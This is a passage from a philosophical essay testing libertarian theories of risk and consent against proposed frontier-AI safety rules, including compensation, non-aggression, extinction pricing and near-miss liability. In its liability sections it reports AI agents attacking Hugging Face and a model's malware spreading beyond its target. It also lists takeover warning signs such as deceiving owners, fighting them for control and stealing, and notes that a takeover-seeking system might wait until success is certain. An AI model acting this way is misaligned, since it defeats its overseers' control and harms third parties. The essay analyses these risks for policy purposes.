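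Nozick held that people may have a right to stop a risky act only on condition that they compensate the person they stop. This was his answer to the objection that people either have the right to stop an act, and then owe nothing, or lack the right, and then should leave it alone. He also explained why the person who is stopped cannot hold out for the highest price he could get. If I pay you not to endanger me, I get only the safety I would have had if you had never existed, as with a protection racket. You can fairly ask me to cover the disadvantage you suffer by being stopped, but not to pay you a share of what my safety is worth to me.

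A frontier developer most closely resembles the manufacturer. Unlike the roulette player, it does not aim at the danger. McCarthy thinks this kind of difference explains why many people tolerate a Sunday drive that puts a neighbour at a one-in-a-million risk of death but would condemn roulette with the same odds. The difference does not affect compensation, though, because Nozick would pay neither. A company told to test its model before release can still sell its older models and, if the tests go well, the new one. Under a total ban it would lose far more, perhaps everything, but its engineers and investors could turn to other work. A specialist with no other way to earn a living would have the strongest claim to payment, but few people with the skills to train a frontier model are in that position.

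The principle covers people whom a rule stops from acting, so it does not clearly cover people who lose the benefits of AI. A rule that delays a drug, for example, does not stop the patient from doing anything, and it leaves the patient no worse off than normal, since nobody else has the drug yet. That result is harsh for someone who dies waiting. Feinberg's scale handles the case better because it counts the value of the conduct to other people.

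A blind man who uses an AI model to read his letters is more like the driver. If the state forbids him to use it, he can no longer do something nearly everyone else does, and the people the rule protects owe him a human reader or a safer model. If the state forbids the company to sell the model, the wording of the principle no longer covers him, but the reason behind it seems to, because he is still disadvantaged for the sake of other people's safety. The driver has a claim to compensation only because his society depends on cars, and more people will have claims like the blind man's as daily life comes to depend on AI. An early prohibition would therefore require less compensation than a late one.

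Nozick thought that his principle would also screen out bad prohibitions. If people gain less from a ban than it would cost them to compensate those it disadvantages, they will not want to pay, and the ban will not happen. This test is weaker than it looks because it ignores lost profits and most delayed benefits. A rule could pass it and still do more damage than it prevents, so premise 6 of the defenders' argument needs its own support. Also, when a ban protects the whole world, many of those who gain live outside the country that would have to pay.

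### Whether rights can cover risk at all

Nozick admitted that he was not comfortable using a principle whose details he had not worked out, and his critics doubted that anyone could work them out. In *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, Railton (1985) argued that the Lockean natural rights Nozick relies on would, if applied consistently to pollution, restrict much of the freedom that Lockeans want to protect. Yet they may be too permissive about risks that never lead to damage. If a developer releases a dangerous model and by luck no harm results, it has not injured anyone or touched anyone's property, so a strict Lockean has trouble saying whom it wronged. Railton considered several repairs and found that they generally raised more problems than they solved.

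McKerlie (1986), in *Rights and Risk*, thought that Nozick's puzzle had an answer, but that the basic nature of a theory of rights still prevented it from handling risk. Such a theory tests each act against the claims of individuals, but an act can be seriously wrong because it spreads a small danger over many people. He thought that adding a separate right not to face risk would not help, since the theorist would still have to say how much risk that right forbids.

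McCarthy defends that right. He avoids paralysis by denying that rights are absolute. If you are away and I will die without a little of your medicine, I may take it, but I must compensate you afterwards. I have infringed your right, but permissibly, because the good I did sufficiently outweighed the burden on you. McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. A short drive imposes a tiny burden and needs little justification, while speeding imposes a larger one that the driver's convenience does not justify, though getting an injured passenger to hospital might. No cutoff is necessary because the justification required grows with the risk.

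This is the best answer to Nozick's puzzle, but it requires a concession from libertarians because it comes close to Feinberg's scale and allows a developer to plead that its model will cure diseases. McCarthy thinks the good must probably be much greater than the burden, and he allows that some burdens may be too heavy for any good to justify. Holm (2016) disagrees in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*. He argues that setting a threshold and requiring compensation for every infringement both run into serious practical problems, and that paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk until someone explains where the threshold lies.

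*Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) tries to make a right against being put at risk workable by counting the rights of the person who takes the risk as well as those of the people exposed. Under a proposal from research at Stockholm University, the strength of a person's right would instead depend on their own attitude to risk. This suits a medical trial better than a catastrophe, because a developer cannot adjust the risk of catastrophe to each person's attitude.

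Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, criticized Nozick's method of treating each risky act as an isolated event in which one person endangers another, although in ordinary life everyone both creates and bears risks. Rabinowitz wanted public rules to govern the whole pattern of risk, made by people chosen through a procedure, perhaps a democratic one. He pointed out that this alone would not require a larger state than Nozick's, only one that makes such rules democratically. Frontier AI differs from the risks he described because very few people create it. That does not weaken the case for rules, and it makes the public less likely to tolerate the risk for its own convenience.

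### A risk to everyone at once

The debate over thresholds may still matter when the danger is that everyone dies, depending on what one measures. McCarthy adapted a case from McKerlie in which a man can dump a chemical in a pond, giving one neighbour a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, or pour it into a river, giving a million people a one-in-a-million risk each. The table compares these with the Sunday drive and two invented AI risks. It assumes 340 million Americans, a world population of eight billion and, for the river, independent risks for each person.

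| Act | Risk to each person exposed | Chance that anyone dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday drive past one neighbour | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.000001 |
| Chemical in the pond | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00001 |
| Chemical in the river | 1 in 1 million | about 63% | 1 |
| 1% chance of an AI-aided attack killing 50 Americans | 1 in 680 million | 1% | 0.5 |
| One-in-a-million chance that AI kills everyone | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |

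A theory based only on the risk to each person treats the last act the same as a Sunday drive. It also permits the attack, since each American's risk is far below any threshold that leaves people free to drive. A theory based on the chance that anyone dies prohibits the attack and the river case but still treats extinction like a car crash. Only the last column distinguishes extinction from the drive, and using it requires adding up the claims of different people. McCarthy is willing to do this, though he calls the topic "notoriously unclear". Nozick would have been much more reluctant, because he objected to sacrificing one person for a greater total good for others.

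A risk to everyone therefore still raises the threshold problem, though the problem is less pressing if the probability is high enough. At the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, each person would face a risk of about 1 in 260, which is thousands of times greater than the risk from the drive and would exceed any plausible threshold. At one in a million, it is again unclear whether the risk exceeds the threshold. The answer then depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and the evidence for that is weakest for extinction.

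For the smaller catastrophes that Anthropic's draft bill covers, the evidence is better but the risk to any one person is tiny. Someone who believes in rights and wants to restrict acts that risk these catastrophes has to consider either the chance that an act will kill someone or the number of people it may kill, not just the risk to each individual. Considering only individual risk would have the strange consequence that a developer could release a model certain to kill 50 Americans, as long as nobody knew which ones, because each American would face a risk of only about 1 in 7 million.

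## The non-aggression principle and accidental risk

Nozick let the state restrain some risks but struggled to say which ones. Stricter libertarians avoid this threshold problem by holding to the non-aggression principle, which permits force only against people who start or directly threaten force, and so never against a mere risk. Murray Rothbard, the anarchist Nozick was trying to answer, was the principle's best-known advocate. If Rothbard was right, premise 4 of the defenders' argument is false.

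### Rothbard's overt act

Rothbard thought people could use force against a threat before it was carried out. In chapter 12 of *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), excerpted in Mises Daily's *The Right to Self-Defense*, he treats a robber who points a gun and demands a wallet as if he had already attacked. But the threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct", and an overt act must show it. Rothbard feared that a looser test would excuse coercive laws. Supporters of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, had argued that the ban was a form of defence because drink made crime more likely. By the same reasoning, a state could force everyone to take vitamins, on the claim that a shortage makes people irritable and irritable people commit crimes.

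A company training an AI model has not aimed a weapon at anyone. Whether the danger from AI is as vague as the danger from missing vitamins depends on the evidence. But Rothbard's test also requires the danger to be immediate, so even a well-documented danger fails if it is not.

Rothbard applied the same test to risk in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982). There he adopts a standard from the legal scholar Randy Barnett, who would allow force only against someone who specifically intends a crime and whose act goes beyond preparation. The act "must be more than 'risky'". Rothbard answers the complaint that this leaves people exposed by arguing that the law cannot reduce risk overall. A rule that lets me strike you sooner makes me safer from you but makes you less safe from me. This is a good answer for two nervous neighbours who each own a gun, but a much weaker one for a testing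 rule that would cost a developer money and reduce the risk of other people's deaths. Rothbard would say that risks are subjective and nobody can compare them, which is hard to believe when one side stands to lose money and the other could die.

Rothbard is very strict once harm occurs. In an American case of 1896, a storekeeper threatened by rioters shot a plainclothes policeman who had come to help him. Rothbard thought the storekeeper should pay, however reasonable his mistake. A developer's good intentions therefore protect it completely until an accident happens. After that they give it no protection, and it may be unable to pay for the harm.

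The victim would still have to win in court, and Rothbard made that very difficult. He would require the plaintiff to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant caused the injury. Statistics are not enough, and his example is the link between smoking and lung cancer. He holds car owners liable for exhaust fumes, but not car manufacturers. In *The Ethics of Liberty*, he argues that a speaker who urges a crowd to burn and loot bears no responsibility for what it does, because each rioter chooses for himself. Mill would have punished that speaker for stirring up a mob outside a corn dealer's house. Under Rothbard's rules, the victims of a terrorist who used an AI model could sue the terrorist but probably not the developer. If the developer's own AI agents broke into a hospital's computers, the people running the agents would presumably be liable, as they would be for a stray shot, though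 Rothbard never considered a tool that picks its own target.

Econlib concludes that these hurdles "completely vitiated" Rothbard's ban on pollution in practice. The same hurdles matter to critics who prefer lawsuits to regulation. Gabriel Weil's proposals, for example, depend on making developers pay for harm that others do with their systems, which Rothbard's courts would seldom allow.

Rothbard would not allow a legislature to fill the gap either. He rejects all safety statutes, including building codes, because they bind even a builder whose buildings stay up and who has wronged nobody. A duty to test AI models before release is the same type of rule. Rothbard adds that when a building collapses, courts often excuse the builder if he followed the code. Legislators could address that problem by specifying that passing a test is no defence in court, but his objection in principle would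 remain.

### A bomb, a power station and an aircraft

Critics like to ask libertarians whether a private citizen may keep a nuclear bomb in his basement. Walter Block, an economist and follower of Rothbard, and his coauthor Matthew Block address this question in *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control* (Block and Block, 2000). Their test is whether a weapon's owner can confine the damage to the people he aims at. Pistols, bazookas and even battleships meet this test, but a hydrogen bomb in a city does not, so the law may forbid it. Rothbard had made the same distinction, which Mises Wire describes as the standard libertarian view. The Blocks would permit the bomb in space, where someone could use it to destroy an approaching meteor.

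They then imagine an owner who wants the bomb only as a work of art, and decide that he may have the casing but not the working device. The Blocks make a large concession here by accepting force against a well-meaning person because of what his property could do. Barnett's test would not permit that force, because the owner has threatened nobody and intends no crime.

They apply this only to weapons. They acknowledge that nobody could confine the damage from an exploding nuclear power station, and that people on the ground never agreed to the risk of a falling aircraft. They still consider nuclear power stations and aircraft legitimate, arguing that otherwise we would also have to ban laboratories that experiment with deadly viruses and baseball stadiums without roofs.

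| Case | Is it a weapon? | Can the owner confine the worst damage to the guilty? | Block and Block's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pistol | Yes | Yes | Legitimate |
| Working hydrogen bomb in a city | Yes | No | Prohibited |
| Nuclear power station | No | No | Legitimate |
| Aircraft over houses | No | No | Legitimate |
| Laboratory with deadly viruses | No | No | Legitimate |

A general-purpose AI model is most like the virus laboratory, because its makers have useful purposes and its worst failure could harm people who had nothing to do with it. By the Blocks' reasoning, the developer may go ahead.

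The answer changes if someone builds an AI system to attack. The system is then a weapon, and the answer depends on whether anyone can aim it. The Blocks require only that accurate use be possible in principle, because every weapon sometimes misses. A system for breaking into one chosen network would probably meet this requirement, even though the harmful software that Mythos 5 published in Anthropic's tests reached a company it had not targeted. A system for designing contagious viruses as weapons would not meet it, because nobody can confine an epidemic to chosen targets.

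An ordinary model that a user could turn into a weapon is a harder case. The Blocks discuss a similar puzzle, in which the bomb's trigger lies a mile from the rest of it, then ten feet, then a millimetre. They find no natural place to draw the line and leave it to the judgement of a reasonable person. By analogy, a model is much further from being a weapon when its developer keeps the files secure and blocks dangerous requests than when anyone can download the files and remove the safeguards. A libertarian who accepts the Blocks' ban on the bomb could therefore support restrictions on publishing some models, depending on what the models can do and how easily users can remove the safeguards.

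I doubt that the distinction between weapons and everything else can bear this much weight, however.

The Blocks are right that no reasonable person would call an aircraft a weapon, but people tolerate aircraft partly because they so rarely crash into houses. If one flight in six did, the people living below would object, however good the pilots' intentions were. They would have a similar complaint about AI at the superforecasters' estimate of about a 1 in 260 chance of extinction. The Blocks could reply that consequences are irrelevant, since they endorse the motto "Justice though the heavens fall", but few people would agree when the danger is to everyone.

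### Objections from other libertarians

In *Six Reasons Libertarians Should Reject the Non-Aggression Principle*, the philosopher Matt Zwolinski argues that the principle treats risk as all-or-nothing. He borrows an example from the economist David Friedman, in which someone plays Russian roulette with a revolver aimed at your head. Zwolinski thinks the principle allows only the two extremes that Nozick rejected: either every risk is aggression, or no risk is until it causes harm. The principle gives no weight to the size of the risk, the value of the activity or the cost of a safer alternative, which most people would ask about.

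Zwolinski also asks whether it would be wrong to scratch someone's finger lightly if that saved the whole world. If the non-aggression principle is absolute, it would be. A few weeks of compulsory testing would burden a developer more than a scratch, but a libertarian who would allow the scratch has already agreed to weigh the harm of coercion against the disaster it prevents.

Friedman objects that the principle, taken strictly, forbids trivial things. The light from your lamp crosses your neighbour's boundary, and so does the carbon dioxide you breathe out. Every aircraft that takes off has some tiny chance of hitting his house, so he could ground it by withholding consent. Rothbard answered part of this objection by arguing that radio waves and other things people cannot sense do not count as invasions unless someone proves that they do harm. His answer permits breathing, but it does not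 resolve the aircraft case, because people can sense a crash.

George H. Smith's *Defending the Non-Aggression Principle* replies that the revolver in Russian roulette is a threat to anyone who has not agreed to play. It treats accidental risks differently, arguing that people who fear a falling aircraft can move house. This reply handles the revolver case, but nobody can escape an engineered epidemic by moving.

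According to a different reply, published by the Mises Institute, social convention determines which risks count as aggression, so the principle can forbid some and allow others. This is more plausible, but anyone who accepts it must give up the claim that rights alone rule out AI safety rules. Societies have had a century to develop conventions about driving but almost no time to develop any about frontier AI. They might come to regard releasing an untested model as aggression, as they now regard waving a loaded gun.

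Bryan Caplan, another libertarian economist, would drop the absolute principle. Block had suggested that people who violate someone's rights for a greater good should welcome their punishment afterwards. In *Block's Epicycle* (Econlib, 2010), Caplan calls this a weird addition to a theory that counterexamples had already defeated. He prefers to treat libertarianism as a presumption. A presumption against coercion allows AI rules if their defenders can justify them.

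### Force before the blow lands

Someone who accepts the non-aggression principle might still defend AI rules as self-defence, since even Rothbard lets a victim act before being harmed. The argument works well against a man who has announced that he will release a virus and has begun to make it. It also covers a company that knowingly helps him, because Rothbard holds members of a conspiracy responsible for its crimes.

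An ordinary developer accepts some chance of causing harm but does not intend it, so Barnett's requirement of specific intent would protect it. The Blocks set a lower bar for self-defence. In one of their examples, an actor rehearsing a part runs at a stranger with a raised rubber knife, shouting "Kill!", and the stranger shoots him dead. They say the stranger acted in self-defence, because a reasonable person would have believed the attack was real. But a reasonable person does not believe that AI companies are trying to kill him. At worst he thinks they are careless, so the argument has to show that carelessness justifies force.

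Defensive force can sometimes be justified against someone who intends no harm. Suppose a farmer is about to demolish his barn with so much dynamite that he will probably bring down the house next door, with a family inside. He wishes them no harm, but hardly anyone would say that the family must wait for the explosion. Intent therefore seems unnecessary when harm is likely and close. If the chance is 1 in 260 and the explosion may come at any time before 2100, the case for stopping him by force is much less clear. A defender of force can reply that an AI catastrophe would kill far more people, but that argument relies on Feinberg's weighing of gravity against probability rather than on self-defence as Rothbard understood it.

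The objection that the threat is not immediate is easier to answer. Waiting for an overt act usually does little harm and helps to show who the aggressor is. But if nobody could stop a dangerous AI system once it was running, people would have to act before then. This reasoning is sound when the danger is well established. Governments have also used it to excuse preventive wars and imprisonment without trial, which is why Rothbard wanted a test that officials could not broaden.

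Self-defence also justifies different rules from the ones most defenders want. It could justify a court in blocking a model that was about to cause a disaster, and the blocking power in Anthropic's draft bill comes fairly close to this. It does not justify making a developer run tests and disclose the results. Rothbard would abolish the subpoena, because he thought nobody may force another person to speak. He would therefore reject a duty to disclose, which is the duty Mill's reasoning makes easiest to defend. Without that duty, a court would seldom learn of a danger in time.

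Everyone has a right of self-defence, so if releasing a model counted as an attack, private citizens could claim a right to use violence against developers. Rothbard's rules give a strong reason against this, because he held that anyone who uses force on a person who turns out to be innocent is himself a criminal. If the superforecasters are right, someone who attacked developers to prevent extinction would have more than a 99 percent chance of attacking people who were not going to cause it. Libertarians who accept a state have a further reason to leave such decisions to courts, which can examine the evidence and order a milder remedy.

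### The price of rejecting premise 4

Rothbard rejects premise 4 outright, and as an anarchist he would deny the state any right to coerce people even if the danger were immediate. The Blocks reject it except for weapons that nobody can aim. Nozick accepts that the state may prohibit some risky acts, and Zwolinski and Caplan leave room for it by treating the case against coercion as a presumption. The outright rejection therefore comes from libertarians who treat non-aggression as absolute, not from all libertarians.

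Friedman is an anarchist too, but he judges institutions by their results. In Friedman, in *The Machinery of Freedom*,

 the objection to government is that good laws benefit everyone, so hardly anyone finds it worth the effort to campaign for them, while a law that favours a small group has eager supporters. That is a reason to doubt premise 6 and not premise 4. It also cuts both ways, since protection from a worldwide catastrophe benefits everyone too, and the private agencies he would put in the state's place could not easily charge all the people they protected.

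Rejecting premise 4 has consequences beyond AI. If nobody may restrain a risk before an overt act, the state may not set fire codes or stop a drunk driver who has not yet hit anyone. A private laboratory in a residential street may grow a lethal virus without air filters, and its neighbours can do nothing until one of them falls ill and proves beyond a reasonable doubt where the infection came from. Some libertarians will accept all of this. Anyone who would require the filters has agreed that the state may use force against a person who means no harm. They can then oppose a testing rule for AI only by arguing that the danger is too small or that the rule would not reduce it at a tolerable cost.

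## Paying people in advance for the risk to their lives

Even a strict libertarian accepts a risk that people have agreed to bear. If a farmer pays the family next door $5,000 to put up with his dynamite, and they know how much he is using, they have no grounds to complain about the danger. Premise 2 of the defenders' argument is that nobody has made such an agreement about frontier AI. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for years that AI could kill everyone, tried to work out what the terms would have to be.

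### Why the money must come first

Nate Soares's essay *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (2023), published under the name So8res, begins with a factory whose lead dust threatens a child next door. A common libertarian answer is that the factory may continue only if its owner pays for the damage. An owner who might cause more damage than he can afford needs insurance. Suppose a hundred firms are worth $1 million each, and each has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 million of damage. No firm could pay for that damage alone, but if each puts $100,000 into a common fund, the fund holds $10 million, enough to cover the one accident expected among them.

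Soares concludes that society should not let people take large risks with others' lives or property unless they can cover the losses. He calls it "just theft with extra steps" when someone keeps the gains and leaves other people with the losses. This is the insolvency problem from Ball's cyberattack example, but Soares describes it as a wrong done to the victims.

The comparison with theft is partly right, because winning a gamble with other people's property does not excuse it. A clerk who takes $1,000 from the till, bets it on a horse, wins and puts it back before closing time has still stolen it, although the shop loses nothing. But the clerk took money, while a developer whose model harms nobody has taken nothing, and Rothbard would have thought that difference decisive. The principle is also stricter than ordinary practice. Many American states require drivers to carry only about $25,000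 of insurance for each person they injure, far less than the cost of a death. Soares allows that some risks are not worth billing for, because collecting the money would cost too much and discourage useful activity. He therefore needs a minimum size of risk below which no payment is due, as Nozick did.

Insurance doesn't work against human extinction, because an insurer would never have to pay a claim and so would sell a developer a cheap policy. Soares therefore wants the developer to pay each person beforehand for exposing them to the risk. One reader correctly objected that a policy which pays out in advance isn't insurance. It is closer to Nozick's option of compensating everyone exposed, whether or not they are harmed.

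This principle requires a developer to pay or stop, but Soares asks for a worldwide shutdown enforced by states. He would prefer that people refuse to trade with companies that don't cover their risks, but he doubts anyone could organize such a boycott. He looks to states because they already exist and because he thinks alliances between them have achieved something similar with nuclear weapons. He does not expect a state-enforced shutdown to work either. He spent years on technical research partly because he had little hope of governments, and he turned to them only when the research fell short.

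A shutdown takes away the developer's option to pay. That makes no difference if the risk is as large as Soares believes, because no company could afford the price. If the risk is much smaller, a developer might be able to pay, and his principle would then let the developer continue. When readers complained that the proposal was underspecified, Soares agreed and said he was defending a principle, not a worked-out policy.

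### What the price would be

One reader supplied the missing numbers. The calculation takes the superforecasters' 0.38 percent chance of extinction by 2100, values the world at 20 times its yearly output, and divides the bill into 77 equal yearly payments. With output at about $100 trillion a year,

0.0038 × 20 × $100 trillion = $7.6 trillion,

which comes to about $99 billion a year. Each of the world's eight billion people would receive $950 in total, or about $12 a year.

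The reader called this a vast underestimate because it leaves out the value of human life. At the American agencies' figure of $10 million a life, each person's share is

0.0038 × $10 million = $38,000.

The total is then $304 trillion, about three years of world output, and the yearly payment rises to $3.9 trillion. The risk is the same, but the bill is 40 times larger because the first method implies a value of $250,000 per person.

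Neither method fits the purpose well. The first values the world as if it were a business for sale. The second uses a figure inferred from what Americans accept for small risks, such as those of a dangerous job, but most people are much poorer than Americans. If the value of a life rises in proportion to output per head, the world average is about $1.6 million and the price is about $6,000 per person. A liberal who wants to pay what people would really accept may have to make an adjustment like this, and so pay a Kenyan far less than a Texan for the same chance of death.

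The probability of extinction affects the price even more than the method does. *The Extinction Tournament*, Astral Codex Ten's discussion of the superforecasters' results, mentions that its writer had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent. The table shows the one-off price per person at four estimates of the probability.

| Estimate of the risk | World valued at 20 years' output | Each life valued at $10 million |
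|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (sceptical forecasters) | $300 | $12,000 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | $950 | $38,000 |
| 3% (specialists in AI risk) | $7,500 | $300,000 |
| 33% (the writer at Astral Codex Ten) | $82,500 | $3.3 million |

The highest figure is 11,000 times the lowest. Even that range understates the uncertainty, because the table treats a large risk as if it were many small ones. Someone who would accept $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death might not accept $3.3 million for a 1 in 3 chance.

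A large industry could conceivably pay $99 billion a year, though with difficulty. No industry could pay $3.9 trillion, so under the second method the principle amounts to a ban. Ball's hypothetical developer is worth $800 billion, or about $100 for each person in the world. The comparison is a little unfair to that developer, because the price covers everything the whole industry might do until 2100. Dividing the bill among companies is also difficult. Each can argue that it adds almost no risk because its rivals would create the same danger without it. If officials accept that excuse from every company, none will have to pay.

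The right instalments also depend on when the risk falls. If the risk is the same every year, equal yearly payments cover each year's share of it. But if most of the danger falls in the next decade, people who die in the fifth year will have received about $60 of the $950 due to them, and much of the rest would have gone to people not yet born. Paying in advance would then require about $760 billion a year for ten years.

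The reader who did the original calculation was uneasy about what it implied for very small risks. Anyone whose work had a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year, or over $40 million if each life were valued at $10 million. Many virologists might owe something, and it would be hard to prove that they didn't.

### Objections to the price

Setting a price requires a probability, and there are no accident records from which an actuary could calculate one. Ordinary betting markets can't easily supply it either, because someone who bets on the end of the world cannot collect. Econlib (2012) described a partial solution called "uninsurance", in which the pessimist receives a dollar now and repays it with a return only if the catastrophe doesn't happen. A pessimist who expects to be dead by then should be willing to promise a large return.

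The repayment would reveal little about the risk of extinction. A lender's other investments would also be worthless after an extinction, so the lender can ignore that possibility and ask for an ordinary return. The suggested repayment is $2 if the borrower can offer collateral and perhaps $4 if not, so its size depends mostly on how much the lender trusts the borrower.

Some people would not accept a serious risk of death at any price. One reader said he would accept a 16 percent chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse any sum if he already had $50 million. A developer must get everyone's consent, so a single rich person could stop it by refusing. Soares's analogy with aircraft applies here only when the risk is small, because planes flying overhead pose so little danger that hardly anyone would demand a large payment to allow them.

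A court or legislature could instead set a standard price for the risk, as it does when the state takes land for a road and pays the owner. People who strongly object would get the same payment as everyone else and would still face the risk. Nozick might allow this where bargaining is impossible, but it is a forced purchase, and many liberals who accept forced purchases of land would not accept them when lives are at risk.

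A company short of cash might promise future wealth instead. One reader imagined OpenAI announcing that if it built superintelligence, it would keep 10 percent of the universe and give humanity the rest. If it then had to pay for the risk, it could raise humanity's share to 91 percent. The offer looks generous because one percent of the universe is worth much more than $100 billion, but it changes nothing for anyone alive today. The same reader also saw a problem with forbidding such offers, because requiring cash might stop a project with a 0.38 percent chance of killing everyone and a 99 percent chance of creating a utopia.

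Soares mentioned borrowing against future success, and a loan is a fair test of the promise. A company that expects to own part of the universe can pledge some of it to investors and give the public the cash it borrows. If investors who understand the technology won't lend against the promise, the public has little reason to accept it as payment. Even if investors would lend, that wouldn't resolve Soares's worry that the universe is not the company's to pledge.

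For a classical liberal, the most important objection is that the payment gives officials too much power. A reader pointed out that it falls on people who have not caused harm, because officials think they might, and that lawmakers could use the same discretion against many activities a free society ought to allow. Soares could reply that courts already estimate uncertain losses, such as a dead child's future earnings, but courts do so after an injury and within a narrower range than the one in the table. An official who can choose between $300 and $3.3 million a head can let any developer continue or put it out of business. A duty to test a model and disclose the results gives officials less power, although charging a price sounds more libertarian.

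### Consent without payment

Hundreds of millions of people use AI models, but this does not show that they have agreed to the risk of a catastrophe. A man who asks a model for medical advice accepts some danger of a wrong answer. He cannot accept the danger of an epidemic on his neighbour's behalf, and he does not clearly accept it for himself, because giving up the product would not make him any safer. David Hume made a similar point in 1748 against philosophers who thought that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He wrote that one might as well say that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea.

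Voting is a better candidate for consent. Democracies decide together about risks that everyone must share, such as those of nuclear power, and expect the losing voters to obey. However, Americans make up only about 4 percent of the people exposed to an American developer's worst accident, and some of them are too young to vote. Nozick also doubted that a vote amounts to consent. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he imagined a slave whose 10,000 masters eventually let him vote with them on what he must do, and asked at what point he had stopped being a slave.

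Even if electing a legislature counts as consenting to the dangers it accepts, that does little to help critics of AI rules. A legislature with the authority to accept a danger for its citizens can also refuse it, or accept it only from developers that test their models. By the same reasoning, citizens would have consented to a law requiring those tests.

A third suggestion is that people would agree to the risk if they understood what they stood to gain. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone now alive will die of something, and a superintelligent system might cure ageing. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if we count only the interests of existing people.

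The simplest version of the argument compares life expectancies. Let p be the chance that everyone dies at once, A the average number of years people have left without superintelligence, and B the number they would have if it went well. Launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × B > A.

If A is 40 years and B is 1,400, this holds for any p below about 97 percent. Bostrom has said that the simple model does not show that such a risk is acceptable, because it ignores how the gains are distributed and the possibility that people value later years less than earlier ones. His more complicated models account for some of this.

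Surgery is a poor analogy for imposing risk without consent, because a surgeon may not operate on an adult who refuses, however good the odds. An operation that is good on average can also be bad for a particular patient. Suppose AI has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone and would otherwise add ten years to each life. For a woman of 80 with 8 years left, expected remaining life would rise to 14.4 years. For a boy of 10 with 70 years left, it would fall to 64, so the woman's consent cannot stand in for his.

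Some adults have explicitly refused. In *Full speed ahead*, a reply to Bostrom, Haggstrom calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He may be wrong about the odds, but the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin observed that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all, and an argument that Haggstrom ought to consent is not evidence that he has.

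Expected benefits do matter to the other half of premise 2, which concerns payment. If AI raised world output by 5 percent, the average person would gain about $625 a year. That would cover the $950 price in less than two years and the $38,000 price in about 61 years. A developer could fairly subtract from what it owes only the gains that depend on taking the risk. If a more careful company would deliver the same benefits a year later, the risky one has contributed only one year's gain of $625, which covers neither price. The $625 is also an average, and some people would gain nothing, such as a translator who loses her work to AI and faces the same danger as its richest investor.

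### Charging for near misses

In *Foom Liability*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to charge developers for the risk without putting a price on extinction. "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so fast that its owners lose control before they notice a problem. For every such catastrophe, Hanson expected many near misses, in which a system tries to deceive its owners and fails, or escapes but can't do much damage. Heavy penalties for near misses would give developers a reason to prevent the conditions that lead to the catastrophe.

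His developers would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had been careful, as people do who use dynamite or keep tigers. They would have to carry insurance, and they would owe

D = (M + H) × F^N.

H is the harm to the victims, and M is a fixed sum added to it. N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm, and each one that did multiplies the bill by F, which is greater than 1. The signs are that the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, worked across a wide range of tasks, deliberately deceived people, had negligent monitors, underwent a large change in values, fought its owners for control, or stole from others.

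Suppose a court found that three of the eight signs had contributed to an attack like the one on Hugging Face, and that the victims lost $1 million. If M is $10 million and F is 3, the developer would owe $11 million × 3³, or $297 million. With all eight signs present, it would owe about $72 billion. Hanson wanted a policy that would cost little if the danger turned out to be small, and this one would, because a developer that never harms anyone pays only for its insurance.

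Hanson left the choice of M and F in the formula open, so people who disagree about the risk will disagree about those values. Gabriel Weil's version of near-miss damages, which he explains in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, bases the penalty on the danger. In his example, a system caused a modest accident but had a 0.01 percent chance of killing a million people and a 0.0001 percent chance of killing everyone. At $10 million a life, the smaller catastrophe adds $1 billion to the expected harm and extinction adds $80 billion. Weil's juries would therefore have to price extinction after all, and he says insurance policies now tend to stop at around $10 billion. He expects jurors to make errors but thinks the incentive will be about right as long as they don't err consistently in one direction.

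Another post, also called *Foom Liability*, proposes requiring the most ambitious laboratories to carry between $10 billion and $100 billion of insurance. By its rough estimate, this would supply only a tenth of the ideal incentive. The requirement might still help with the post's main concern, a laboratory that is overconfident about safety but responds rationally to the cost of a medium-sized accident. An insurer could charge such a company for a 5 percent chance of starting a small war even if neither believed that AI might cause extinction. However, the post puts a 55 percent chance on some firms evading the requirement by designing software that falls just outside the legal definition.

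Near misses may also never come. One reader of Overcoming Bias noted that people who fear such a takeover also expect the system to know to wait until it is almost certain to succeed. The reader was not convinced by their arguments and, like Hanson, thought near misses would probably come first. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not wait, which suggests that today's systems produce near misses, but they were not trying to take over. Developers might also learn to prevent the small, embarrassing incidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known believer in that danger, still said he could see Hanson's scheme helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

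It suits a liberal better than Soares's payment in one respect, because a court acts only after someone has suffered harm. But a $297 million bill for a $1 million loss is mostly a charge for what might have happened, and Rothbard would reject it. It also pays the wrong people, since most of those the developer endangered were not injured and cannot sue. Hanson later added that part of the money should go to a much wider group than the victims. Even if the money reached everyone, it would arrive after the developer had taken the risk, and nobody would have had the chance to refuse.

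## Hayek on external harm, general rules and planning

Soares and Hanson both wanted developers to pay for the danger they create, but neither could say what the right amount was. Hayek considered the same difficulty with ordinary pollution and concluded that where nobody can charge owners for the damage they do, the state has to use something other than prices.

### Smoke, poison and the price mechanism

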